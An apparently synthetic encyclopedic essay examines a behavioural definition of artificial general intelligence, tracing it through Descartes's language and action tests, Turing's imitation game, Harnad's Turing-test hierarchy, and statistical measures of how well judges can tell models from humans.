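# Defining artificial general intelligence as a model indistinguishable from a human in its effects on the physical world

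## The definition and where its parts come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's, as opposed to one that does a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People who use the term disagree about what would count. Under one proposal, the indistinguishability definition, a model is generally intelligent if it can act on the physical world, through speech or action, in ways indistinguishable from a human's. This definition is behavioural, meaning it concerns only what a system does, not how it works inside or whether it feels anything.

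Five parts of that sentence need interpreting before anyone could apply it to a real system:

- *Model.* In current usage a model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. A bare program has no mouth and no hands, so someone has to decide whether the loudspeaker or the robot arm belongs to the thing on trial.
- *Effects.* A spoken warning moves some air, and it may also make a driver brake. The comparison with a human could be about the words, about the movement that produces them, or about what happens as a result.
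- *Speech or action.* The "or" could mean that either is enough, or that the model has to manage both. On the first reading a chatbot might qualify without ever lifting anything. On the second it needs a body.
- *Human.* A surgeon and a six-year-old have very different effects on an operating theatre. The definition needs a reference human, meaning the person or population with whom the machine is compared.
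- *Indistinguishable.* Somebody has to try to tell the difference and fail, and the answer will depend on who tries, for how long and with what instruments.

The definition's wording has no known author. Its pairing of speech with action comes from René Descartes in 1637, and its standard of indistinguishability comes mostly from Alan Turing in 1950, though neither man was defining intelligence.

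### Descartes's two tests

Descartes, a French philosopher who held that the mind is a separate substance from the body, imagined in Part V of his *Discourse on Method* that God had built machines to look and behave like people. He thought there were two very certain ways to tell such machines from real people, which the philosopher Keith Gunderson later named the language test and the action test.

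Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, and even words that fit what is happening to its body. It might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that could vary its words enough to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as "even the most stupid human beings can do" (translated by Massey in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*). His language test therefore requires a wide range of responses, but no single answer has to be clever.

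The action test works the same way. A machine might do many things as well as people do, or better, but it would inevitably fail at others, and those failures would show that it had been acting from the arrangement of its organs and not from understanding. Descartes expected this because he saw reason as a "universal instrument", usable in every situation, whereas an organ needs a particular disposition for each action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough organs to handle everything that comes up in a life.

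Descartes deliberately did not treat high performance at one thing as a sign of mind. Some animals show more skill than we do in some of their actions and none at all in others. He argued that if the skill were a sign of mind, these animals would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything. A clock made of wheels and springs also keeps time more exactly than a person can.

The strength of the argument about organs depends on what Descartes thought a machine could do, and his readers differ. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, takes him to mean that a machine without reason gives the same response to the same stimulus, copes with a fixed and finite number of circumstances, and cannot acquire new dispositions. If so, any machine that learns refutes the argument. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, finds a less rigid machine in Descartes's physiology. The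 fluid that Descartes supposed to run through the nerves reshapes the brain as it flows, so later responses depend on earlier ones, and a body without a mind can adapt and learn a little. Wheeler therefore reads "organs" as special-purpose subsystems, each of which may learn within its own domain. The claim is then that no collection of such subsystems adds up to a generalist, which is much harder to dismiss. Wheeler's reading seems the better one, partly because Descartes wrote in a letter of 1630 that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away the next time it heard the music, a learned response he could explain without a reasoning soul.

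Wheeler also suggests treating the language test as a special case of the action test, since answering whatever people say is one instance of coping with whatever happens. Erion (2001), in *The cartesian test for automatism*, also emphasises the action test, arguing that it is best understood as a test of common sense rather than, as in the traditional view, a test of whether an agent acts on principles. Erion argues that this makes it a stronger test than Turing's and that AI research should consider using it as a guide. On this interpretation, the revealing failures would be everyday ones, such as when a robot that can assemble an engine cannot deal with a spilt drink.

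It is less clear what Descartes thought success would prove. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that the two tests were meant only to expose mechanisms, and that passing them proves nothing because a sufficiently complex machine might survive every attempt to expose it. Newman concedes that on the standard interpretation, passing would also prove the presence of reason. Newman illustrates how a mechanism is exposed with a wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This looks like forethought, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. A reasoning creature would have changed its plan, so the original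 behaviour was not reasoning either.

Even Descartes, who claimed that no machine would pass, left a little room for one that did. He called it "morally impossible" for a machine to act in all of life's situations as our reason makes us act. Abramson points to Descartes's later explanation of moral certainty as certainty good enough for ordinary life. People who have never been to Rome, for example, have no doubt that it is a town in Italy.

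The indistinguishability definition includes both of Descartes's tests, the first as "speech" and the second as "action", but drops his prediction that machines must fail them. Descartes used the tests to exclude impostors, while the definition uses them to identify machines that qualify as AGI. The definition also adds a requirement. Descartes asked for *appropriate* responses to anything said or anything that happens, but they didn't have to look human. A machine that answered every question sensibly in an obviously mechanical style would pass his language test but fail the definition. The requirement to look human comes from Turing.

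### Turing's game

Turing, the British mathematician, very probably knew both of Descartes's tests. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". In Turing's copy, now in the archive of King's College, Cambridge, Abramson found heavy pencil lines beside two passages. Turing quoted one of them in his own 1950 paper. The other is Jefferson's summary of Descartes, which includes both the language test and the action test, and the line beside it was drawn hard enough to dent five pages. Whether Turing got his idea from the tests is more speculative, and Abramson allows that they may only have helped to crystallize it.

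*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it requires defining "machine" and "think", and if those definitions followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll. Turing thought this absurd, so within a paragraph he replaced the question with one about a game.

The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while B tries to help. They type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took A's part as when the game is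 played with a man and a woman.

Later in the paper a man takes B's part, and most readers now understand the game as a machine against a human of either sex. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper, suggests that Turing included the man-and-woman version for scoring, to supply an error rate for comparison. People now use "Turing test" for any test in which a judge converses by text with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing's 1950 form, in which the judge faces one machine and one human at once, is the three-party test.

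The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, claiming it was never any good at poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but a machine should make some mistakes to pass for a person, because performing too well can reveal that it is a machine. This requirement separates his standard from Descartes's.

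Turing deliberately excluded the body from his test. He wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, even if a chemist learned to make it. He did not wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players can brag about their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing left sense organs out of the test too, though he took them seriously as a way of building a thinking machine. At the end of the paper he recommended trying two routes, one through abstract activities such as chess and the other through giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English.

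The indistinguishability definition brings back physical competence, which Turing had removed from his test, at least if the "or" in the definition requires both speech and action. It still leaves out skin and good looks. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, had already included physical competence in his Total Turing Test, which covers everything a person can do with a body. Hauser (1993) noted in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that Harnad's test closely echoes Descartes's action test.

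### Tests, evidence and definitions

Litmus paper turns red in acid, so dipping it in a liquid is a test for acid. A red strip is evidence that the liquid is an acid, though a chemist might discount it on learning that somebody had dyed the strip beforehand. The definition of "acid" is what the word means, which is separate from both the test and the evidence and would still hold if nobody had ever made litmus paper.

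Philosophers explain the difference between a definition and a test in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is *sufficient* for general intelligence if everything that meets it is generally intelligent, and *necessary* if everything generally intelligent meets it. In Copeland's example, breathing spontaneously is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, because a patient on a ventilator is also alive. A strict definition has to give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and it has to hold in imagined cases as well as actual ones. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, to use another of Copeland's examples, then such a man is a bachelor in every possible world. A test can meet a weaker standard, since it only has to work on the things people will actually test.

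Turing seems to have meant his game as a test. He called it a "criterion" for thinking, and in the paper he raised an objection to treating it as anything more. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that if a machine *can* play the game satisfactorily, we need not be troubled by it. He therefore accepted that a thinking machine might lose, which means that winning the game is not a necessary condition for thinking.

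Two years later Turing was blunter, saying "I don't want to give a definition of thinking" in a discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it in London on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Proudfoot's *The Turing Test* (2024) concludes, as Copeland does, that Turing considered doing well in the game sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and therefore not a definition of it.

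Many people have read Turing as offering a definition. Copeland quotes three who do: the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French. Their reading has some basis, since Turing wrote that his questions about the game "replace" the original one. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti instead call the test necessary but insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds this so far from Turing's text that they must have some other test in mind. Given the 1950 objection and the 1952 remark, the case for a definition is weak.

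Abramson goes further and doubts that Turing thought behaviour alone was sufficient. In several places Turing suggested that a thinking machine must be able to surprise even people who know its program. In 1951 he described arranging a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form its makers had already planned, and called this a gross form of cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside. Abramson concludes that Turing treated winning the game as a sign of some further property inside the machine, and was making an empirical bet that any winner would have that property. Abramson pieces this interpretation together from scattered remarks, and a reader can accept that Turing offered no definition without accepting the interpretation.

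A game can also give more or less evidence, whereas a definition is either satisfied or not. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates that forecast from the test itself, and notes that success should raise our confidence by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the people involved and the number of games, so one lucky win against a novice is weak evidence. Evidence can also be overturned, as in the philosopher James Moor's example of a machine that does well until someone discovers a person running it by remote control.

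The indistinguishability definition claims more than Turing did. Taken literally, its "if" states only a sufficient condition, but people who offer a sentence of this form as a definition normally mean "if and only if", which adds the necessary condition that Turing declined to assert. The definition could therefore be wrong in two ways. A system might pass without being intelligent, and the standard candidate is Block's lookup-table machine, an imaginary device that converses by retrieving stored replies and works nothing out. A system might also be intelligent and fail, perhaps because it is too quick at arithmetic, which would refute the definition but not Turing's claim.

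Whether a good test can replace a definition depends on the use. A forecaster who asks when AGI will arrive needs to be able to say whether it has arrived by a given date, and a merely sufficient condition can show that it has but never that it has not. This problem is worse for two companies that tie payments or rights to the arrival of AGI, because one may gain from a "yes" and the other from a "no", and a court would have to be able to rule for either. For a legislator who attaches duties to AGI, the main danger is treating the test as a necessary condition, since a very capable system that behaves nothing like a person would then fall outside the law. Research laboratories need the least, only a goal and a way to measure their distance from it. Proudfoot argues for having a test because without one nobody can assess progress towards human-level AI. A laboratory that aims at a condition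 that is sufficient but not necessary will, at worst, build something more like a human than it had to.

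## Which effects count: words, movements and results

Speech is physiologically a kind of action, although the phrase "speech or action" suggests that the two are separate ways of affecting the world. *Neural bases of freedom and responsibility* (Gruart and Delgado-García, 2023) paraphrases the English neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington as holding that all we can do is activate muscles, whether to cut down a forest or to recite a poem. To say a word, a person breathes out and uses the muscles of the larynx, tongue and lips to shape the moving air. Typing and sign language use the muscles of the hands. In *The real reason for brains* (2011), the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert argues that brains evolved to control movement and not to think or feel. According to a University of Cambridge notice for another of his lectures, "movement is the only way we have of affecting the world" apart from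 sweating. The body also warms its surroundings, but that is hardly an action.

A chatbot whose voice comes out of a loudspeaker is therefore acting on the physical world in the same sense as a person who talks. This makes the "or" in the definition risky, because if speech is only one kind of movement, and one kind is enough, then any other kind might be enough too. A good player piano might strike the keys so much like a pianist that a listener in the next room couldn't tell the difference, but nobody thinks a player piano is generally intelligent. Speech can stand in for other kinds of movement only because people can use it to respond to almost anything, which was the point of Descartes's language test.

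In people, words always come with movements, but a machine can produce either without the other. When Wolpert gave the Cambridge lecture, computers could beat grandmasters at chess, but no robot could handle a chess piece as deftly as a six-year-old.

### Getting a pipe repaired

"Effects" could mean the words and bodily movements that a person or machine produces. It could also mean their immediate results, such as a cleaned room or a signed contract, or their long-run consequences. Even in an ordinary job, whether a machine is indistinguishable from a human can depend on which meaning is used.

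Suppose a pipe under a kitchen sink is leaking, and the householder asks somebody to get it repaired. A person might tighten the nut on the joint or phone a plumber. A text-only model, a chatbot that takes in and produces only text, can't tighten the nut. But if it has access to a program that reads its words aloud over the phone, it can explain the problem to a plumber, agree a price and give the address, and the plumber can then repair the pipe.

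If immediate results count, the model has passed, because nobody who inspected the sink and the bill could tell whether a person or a program had made the call. It might also pass on words alone, provided the plumber noticed nothing odd. But it fails if movements count, because a person could have done many things in that kitchen that the model cannot do. A robot that mended the pipe with an arm like an elephant's trunk would also fail on movement, because it can do the job but not in a way that any human could.

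The long-run consequences are harder to judge. Whether the joint leaks again in January would depend mostly on the plumber, but somebody who had knelt under the sink might have noticed that the next joint was corroding and prevented a second leak. Scale also matters, because one model can call plumbers for a million households on the same day. Each call could be indistinguishable from a person's even if the calls together affected the plumbing trade in a way no one person could.

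One weakness of judging by results is that the plumber did most of the work. A cheap water sensor that texts a plumber whenever the floor gets wet would get the same result. But a person who rings a plumber hasn't mended the pipe either, and we don't think them less intelligent for it. One fair solution is to compare the model with a person who also has only a telephone, and to vary the requests enough that no sensor could handle them. Judging by results would then have changed the reference human from someone who is free to walk into the kitchen to someone who isn't.

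The definition requires a model to act *in ways* indistinguishable from a human's. "Ways" suggests the manner of acting as well as its results, so the wording favours counting words and movements too. Most people who would use a definition of AGI probably care more about results. In the household test proposed by the robotics researcher Jim Fan, for example, a judge looks at a tidied home without seeing who tidied it. Long-run results make a poor test, though, because nobody can wait that long or separate the model's contribution from everyone else's.

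### Harnad's hierarchy

Stevan Harnad's work contains the most detailed account of how much of a person a machine might have to match. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a person must be unable to tell the candidate's way of doing things from the way real people do them. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, made this test the middle level of five:

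- *t1: fragments.* A program that only plays chess reproduces a small part of what people can do. The small "t" stands for "toy". Anyone can tell a toy from a person by asking it to do something else, so Harnad does not count this level as a Turing test at all, and in 2001 placed every existing model of the mind here.
- *T2: written conversation.* The candidate is a pen-pal who can correspond about anything, with any number of people, for a lifetime if necessary, and never give them a reason to suspect that it isn't human.
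- *T3: everything a person can do with a body.* This is the Total Turing Test. The candidate is a robot that can recognise, handle and describe things as we do, and it must also pass T2. Its looks don't matter, though its facial expressions do, and Harnad thinks blushing and the widening of the pupils arguably belong here too.
- *T4: internal structure.* The candidate's insides also work like ours, so closely that surgeons could swap parts between it and a person, but it consists of synthetic materials.
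- *T5: physical identity.* The candidate consists of real biological molecules, and no physical measurement could tell it from a human being.

T2 is much harder than the five-minute game in Turing's forecast. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, dismisses scoring the test by percentages as "numerology". The aim is to build something that really has the capacity, just as aircraft designers aim to build something that really flies, and a machine that can only taxi along the ground doesn't count as a plane.

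Harnad considers T3 the right standard and supports this with a thought experiment. In it, you learn that nine close friends you have known for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only up to T3, three up to T4 and three up to T5. Which of them can we safely deprive of their civil rights? Harnad's answer is none, and most readers will probably agree. But the question is about how to treat old friends when a mistake would be terrible, so someone with serious doubts about the three T3 robots could give the same answer out of caution alone.

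The indistinguishability definition's place in the hierarchy depends on how the "or" in "through speech or action" is read. If speech alone is enough, the definition sits at about T2, or slightly higher if the speech has to be aloud. If the model needs both speech and action, it sits at T3. It doesn't reach T4 because it counts only effects produced through speech or action. People bleed when cut, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up their brain waves. These effects on the physical world would distinguish a person from a robot, but they are neither speech nor action.

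The definition also differs from Harnad's tests in what passing would prove. Harnad wants to know whether a candidate has a mind, meaning that it feels things, and he treats being intelligent, understanding and having a mind as the same question. The definition is behavioural and leaves feelings out, so some arguments for T3 don't support reading the "or" as "and".

### Why conversation might not be enough

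One argument that does carry over is that more mechanisms can produce part of a system's performance than all of it, because anything that can do the whole can also do the part. Many possible mechanisms can play chess, but fewer could also hold a conversation, and fewer still could also cook a meal. Harnad compares testing a fragment of a system's performance to devising laws of motion for only some motions of some objects in some situations. Infinitely many wrong laws would fit, and most of them could not be extended to everything else. Conversation is only a fragment of what people do, though a very large one, since people can talk about anything.

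The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how many mechanisms could pass a lifetime test conducted by letter, or whether the surplus ones would be unintelligent. Harnad cares about the number partly because he wants to reverse-engineer the human mind. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine is generally intelligent can worry less about whether it works as we do. The remaining practical worry is that a mechanism that fits only the behavior we tested may fail outside it.

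The argument also fails to explain why Harnad stops at T3, since matching the brain as well would eliminate still more mechanisms. Harnad replies that some details of the brain must matter to having a mind and others must be irrelevant, and that we have no way of knowing which are which. He adds that we don't scan each other's brains before accepting that other people have minds. Neuroscience might provide useful clues for building a T3 robot, but we would judge those clues by how well the robot performed. T3 is a sensible place to stop, but the justification is now everyday practice rather than the number of mechanisms eliminated. Everyday practice gives T3 only limited support over T2, since, as Harnad agrees, we would credit a lifelong pen-pal with a mind without ever meeting them.

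Harnad's better-known argument, symbol grounding, is that words need a bodily link to the things they refer to. Someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone would go round in circles, because each definition leads to more words, unless they already knew some of them from experience. A computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. When its letters seem to be about flowers, the reader is connecting the word "flower" to flowers. Our own thoughts can't get their meaning from someone else's interpretation, because that person's thoughts would need an interpreter too.

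Harnad's solution is to ground a system's symbols in its capacity to discriminate, identify and manipulate the objects they stand for. Attaching a camera to a computer would not be enough, because Harnad expects the connection to objects to affect how the whole system works. The 1992 paper gives the example of a flower enclosed with a birthday letter. A pen-pal that receives only text couldn't tell you the flower's colour, or even that there was a flower, unless you mentioned it. Many of today's chatbots accept photographs and could name the colour. It isn't obvious how this affects the example, because the user's camera senses the flower and turns it into numbers before the model receives anything.

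Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, makes the same point with the example of hamburgers, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam. People who understand the word can go from things to words, for example by saying that none of the pizza, taco and kebab in front of them is a hamburger. They can also go from words to actions, for example by following spoken directions to the nearest Burger King. Schweizer calls the rules for these moves language entry and language exit rules. A program that only exchanges text has neither kind of rule, so the word "hamburgers" in its output doesn't refer to hamburgers.

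Harnad makes two separate claims. The first, which he describes as a hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong, is that nothing could pass T2 without the bodily capacities of T3, even though T2 never tests them directly. The second is that if something without those capacities did pass, its words would mean nothing to it. The "or" in the definition is harmless if the first claim is true, because any model that fully matched us in speech would also have the capacity for action. If that claim is false, a model could qualify through speech and be unable to do anything else.

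### Hauser's objection

Larry Hauser's *Reaping the Whirlwind*, a reply to Harnad's 1991 paper, argues that the case for T3 conflicts with Harnad's own scepticism. Harnad wrote that there is "no evidence for me that anyone else but me has a mind", because the only way to check would be to *be* the other person, and all possible behaviour is equally compatible with the absence of a mind. Hauser objects that if behaviour is no evidence of a mind, a robot's behaviour cannot be better evidence than a pen-pal's.

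Harnad replied in 2001 that T3 is better in other respects. It is a better guide for someone trying to reproduce human capacities and harder to fake, since a robot gives us more chances to detect a fake. On this view, we can never have positive evidence that anyone else is conscious, but failure to match a person could count as negative evidence.

That reply doesn't really work if evidence means whatever should change our confidence. Let M be the claim that the candidate has a mind. Before the test, our confidence in M should be an average of what it would be after each outcome, weighted by how likely the outcomes are:

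P(M) = P(M | pass) × P(pass) + P(M | fail) × P(fail)

If failing a test would lower our confidence that a machine thinks, and both outcomes are possible, then passing must be at least slight evidence that it does, because our confidence beforehand should equal the average of our confidence after each outcome, weighted by how likely each is. Harnad could avoid this conclusion, since he said in 1991 that accepting Turing's criterion isn't a matter of scientific evidence and that you either accept it or you don't. But then it is hard to see how T3 could be *better* evidence. Hauser would rather give up the idea that thought depends on a private consciousness nobody else can check, and accept that passing even Turing's original test is evidence of thought, perhaps strong evidence.

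Hauser also asked how T2 could fall short as evidence of intelligence if only something with T3 capacities could pass it, since passing would then prove that the candidate had those capacities. Harnad answered that T2 falls short only for a pure computer program that passes without any grounding. He rejects such a program because of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules. This answer is consistent, but it means that a candidate could pass T2 without T3 capacities only if Harnad's own hypothesis about bodies is false.

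Hauser's objection mostly does not apply to the indistinguishability definition, because the definition makes no claim about consciousness. Watching a machine both mend pipes and talk about them is better evidence of whether it has a person's range of abilities than only talking to it.

### Schweizer's demand for a whole kind

Schweizer thinks that Searle's argument fails against a T3 robot, but that T3 is still too easy. The reason comes from externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that what our words refer to depends partly on things outside our heads. Most English speakers can refer to gold without knowing that it is the element with atomic number 79 or being able to tell it from chalcopyrite, a yellowish mineral. They can do this because they have come across samples of gold and belong to a community with experts who can tell the difference. Similarly, Schweizer can talk about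 Madagascar without having been there.

A newly built robot programmed with English has no such history. It has never touched water, so its word "water" is no better connected to water than a chatbot's. Schweizer concedes that this problem might fade, since a robot that spent years washing dishes and talking to people might eventually count as a member of the English-speaking community.

Even then, the robot would be fitting into a language and culture that humans had already made. Schweizer's Truly Total Turing Test therefore assesses whether a whole kind of system, rather than a single robot, could produce a language and culture comparable to ours. This applies the long-run reading of "effects" to a species. One person can get a pipe mended, but plumbing and the words for it took many people a very long time to develop.

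This standard seems far too demanding for the definition, which compares "a model" with "a human", both singular. No individual human invented English, and we don't withhold judgement about a child's intelligence until we know whether a population of similar children could have done so. The test would also be nearly impossible to run on current language models, because they have already absorbed our culture from human writing. But Schweizer does identify something that a test of individuals can miss. A machine might behave impeccably in a world that people had arranged and described for it, even if machines of its kind could not have managed without us.

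### Harnad on language models

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine that a candidate could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any. Language models talk fluently about objects, and they learned to do so mainly from text. Their fluency makes the hypothesis that T2 requires a body look much less likely, though it doesn't refute it, since nobody has tested a model for a lifetime.

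In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 blog post made up largely of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, Harnad says the models succeed because they "cheat". They have taken in what Harnad calls the "Big Gulp", an enormous quantity of text by people whose words *were* grounded, and they use it like crib notes. Harnad thinks their fluency most likely comes from the structure already latent in that language.

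Harnad is also as sure that language models don't feel as he is that people and most animals do, and he attributes this confidence to empathy, not argument. Yet he says in the same post that humans have never before met anything non-human with a capacity for language even remotely like ours, and so have evolved no "cheater protections". That seems to be a reason to distrust both our sense that chatbots feel and our sense that they don't. When Claude's reply made much the same point, Harnad was "tempted" to plead no contest, but then returned to the charge of cheating.

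Under a behavioural definition the charge has no force by itself. If a model's words are indistinguishable from a person's, it doesn't matter that the model got them from other people. Schweizer's knowledge of Madagascar is second-hand too. But the charge does undermine the idea that speaking well shows an ability to act. If conversation requires grounding but somebody else's grounding will do, then a model can talk about the physical world using what other people learned with their bodies. It could explain how to tighten the nut under the sink because plumbers have written about it, and this would be almost no evidence that it could control a hand well enough to do it.

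## What "indistinguishable" means and how it is measured

Whichever effects count, a definition of "indistinguishable" must specify who the judge is, what the judge may do, how long the judge has, and how far the judge's accuracy can exceed chance before the model fails.

Turing's forecast specified all four, and allowed the judge to be right up to 70% of the time. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, notes that strict indistinguishability would mean the judge is right 50% of the time, and suggests that Turing chose 70% as a reasonably challenging goal for the time. Kabbach also quotes Moor's version of the question, which is whether an interrogator's chance of being right "after n minutes or m questions" is significantly greater than 50%. The answer may well depend on n and m.

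It can also change with the judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) compared people with nine AI models as judges of the same spoken dialogues. The people were right 73% of the time and the models 45% on average, so anyone relying on the models would have missed a difference that people could hear. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that Turing's game doesn't specify the judge, although success depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. Kabbach replies that Turing's "average interrogator" is a statistical abstraction, the average verdict of a jury. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, but it can also hide skill. If half the jurors were always right and half always wrong, the jury would average 50%.

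The result of a Turing test also depends on its design. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested the same small language model in two versions of the test. In the simple version, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes with a human and the model side by side, and the judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge was right. Accuracy was 68% in the simple version and 93% in the enhanced one, or 44% and 71% when the model was told to imitate a person. Each group had only 29 to 41 judges, and the versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. The simple version also had no human partners, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 100% without being able to tell people from machines.

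### The best possible judge

A judge's distinguishing advantage is their rate of correct answers minus the 50% they would get by guessing. A judge who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 5 percentage points. The advantage may be this small because the judge is inattentive or looking for the wrong things. To learn about the model rather than the judge, we can ask how well the best possible judge would do, one who knows exactly how often people and the model each behave in every possible way.

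How often a judge can tell a model from a human depends on how much their behaviour overlaps. Suppose the judge asks "How are you?" and gets a one-word reply. People say "fine" 60% of the time and "tired" 40%, while the model says "fine" 80% of the time and "tired" 20%. The judge has no other information, so the best strategy is to guess "model" after "fine" and "human" after "tired". If half the candidates are human, this strategy is right 60% of the time.

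Total variation distance (TV) measures the lack of overlap. It runs from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for patterns with no behaviour in common. If H(x) is the probability that a human produces behaviour x, and M(x) is the probability that the model does, then

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible behaviours. In the example this is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies a standard result from decision theory to show that the smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In other words,

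best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

which gives 60% again. To see why, note that after each behaviour the best judge names whichever source was more likely to produce it. Their accuracy is therefore half the sum, over all behaviours, of the larger of H(x) and M(x). The larger of two numbers is half their total plus half the gap between them. Since H and M each add up to 1, the larger values add up to 1 + TV, and half of that is ½ + TV/2.

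The formula assumes that half the candidates are machines. Outside an experiment, machines may be much rarer, and then most of the candidates that an accurate judge labels as machines can still be human. Schnell describes a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. If only 1% of essays are AI-written, about 84% of the essays the detector flags were written by humans.

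A judge who can ask questions has some control over the total variation, because they can choose questions that people and the model would answer differently and base each new question on the last answer. Schnell adds that extra evidence can never make the best possible judge worse, since that judge could ignore it.

Real judges can fall far short of this limit. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of short written answers to the same question about a story, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used only 12 features of the text, such as punctuation and typing errors, identified which was which 92.5% of the time. People did much worse. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.27 when asked to pick the human's answer and 0.77 when asked to pick the AI's, while GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on both tasks.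 People struggled partly because they still took long answers as a sign of AI. This had worked for the older GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5 wasn't told to pass for human, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could have done so.

The best possible judge would need to know every probability, so nobody can consult one. It is more practical to name a family of judges and require that none of them do much better than guessing. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) calls two sources indistinguishable "up to" such a family. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) explains that cryptographers do something similar. No judge with limited computing power can tell the output of a pseudorandom number generator from truly random numbers, and that is good enough for encryption.

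Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence using a family of judges. Given examples of some concept, a system is intelligent with respect to that concept if it can produce new examples that no judge in the family can separate from the originals by more than a tolerance ε. Ng also requires the judges' margin of error to be smaller than ε, just as confirming that two rods match to the millimetre requires a ruler marked more finely than in centimetres.

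### Judges who are wrong too often

Real judges can do worse than a coin toss, although the best possible judge cannot. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that when GPT-4.5 played a particular kind of person, judges in a three-party test picked it as the human in 73% of rounds. Reversing every answer would have raised the judges' accuracy from 27% to 73%, an advantage of 23 points over a coin toss. By the formula above, the total variation between what a judge sees when the human is on the left and when the human is on the right must be at least 0.46. GPT-4.5 was therefore clearly distinguishable, in the mathematical sense, from the people it played against.

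Whether it passed depends on how the standard treats win rates above 50%. Jones and Bergen count a machine as failing only if its win rate is significantly below 50%, so 73% is a pass. Ng's definition uses the absolute difference from 50%, so 73% is as bad as 27%. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never beat a human at this game, and that if judges are right less than 50% of the time, the experiment went wrong. That seems too strong, because the judges may have had a mistaken idea of what people are like, and the model may have fitted that idea better than the people did.

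One practical reason to be lenient is that judges don't know to reverse their answers until somebody tells them the results. After that, the machine's advantage may disappear, because a machine that wins 73% of rounds has a distinctive manner that people can learn to recognise. A machine that wins 50% of rounds against every judge, including those who have studied it, has no manner that they can recognise. Ng's reading fits the literal meaning of "indistinguishable" better, although someone who only wants to know whether a model can pass as a person may reasonably prefer Jones and Bergen's.

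Other studies have also found reversed judges. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the AI's answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was correct. When they asked it to pick out the human's answer, it still tended to choose the longer one and did significantly worse than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. A judge who took the same colloquial language as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided rounds, but new rounds would be needed to confirm the pattern.

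### Small differences add up

A 5-point advantage sounds negligible, and over a single observation it is. Now suppose that a judge makes 101 independent observations of the same candidate, each of which would lead to the right answer 55% of the time, and goes with the majority. The chance that at least 51 of the 101 point the right way is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.84, for k from 51 to 101

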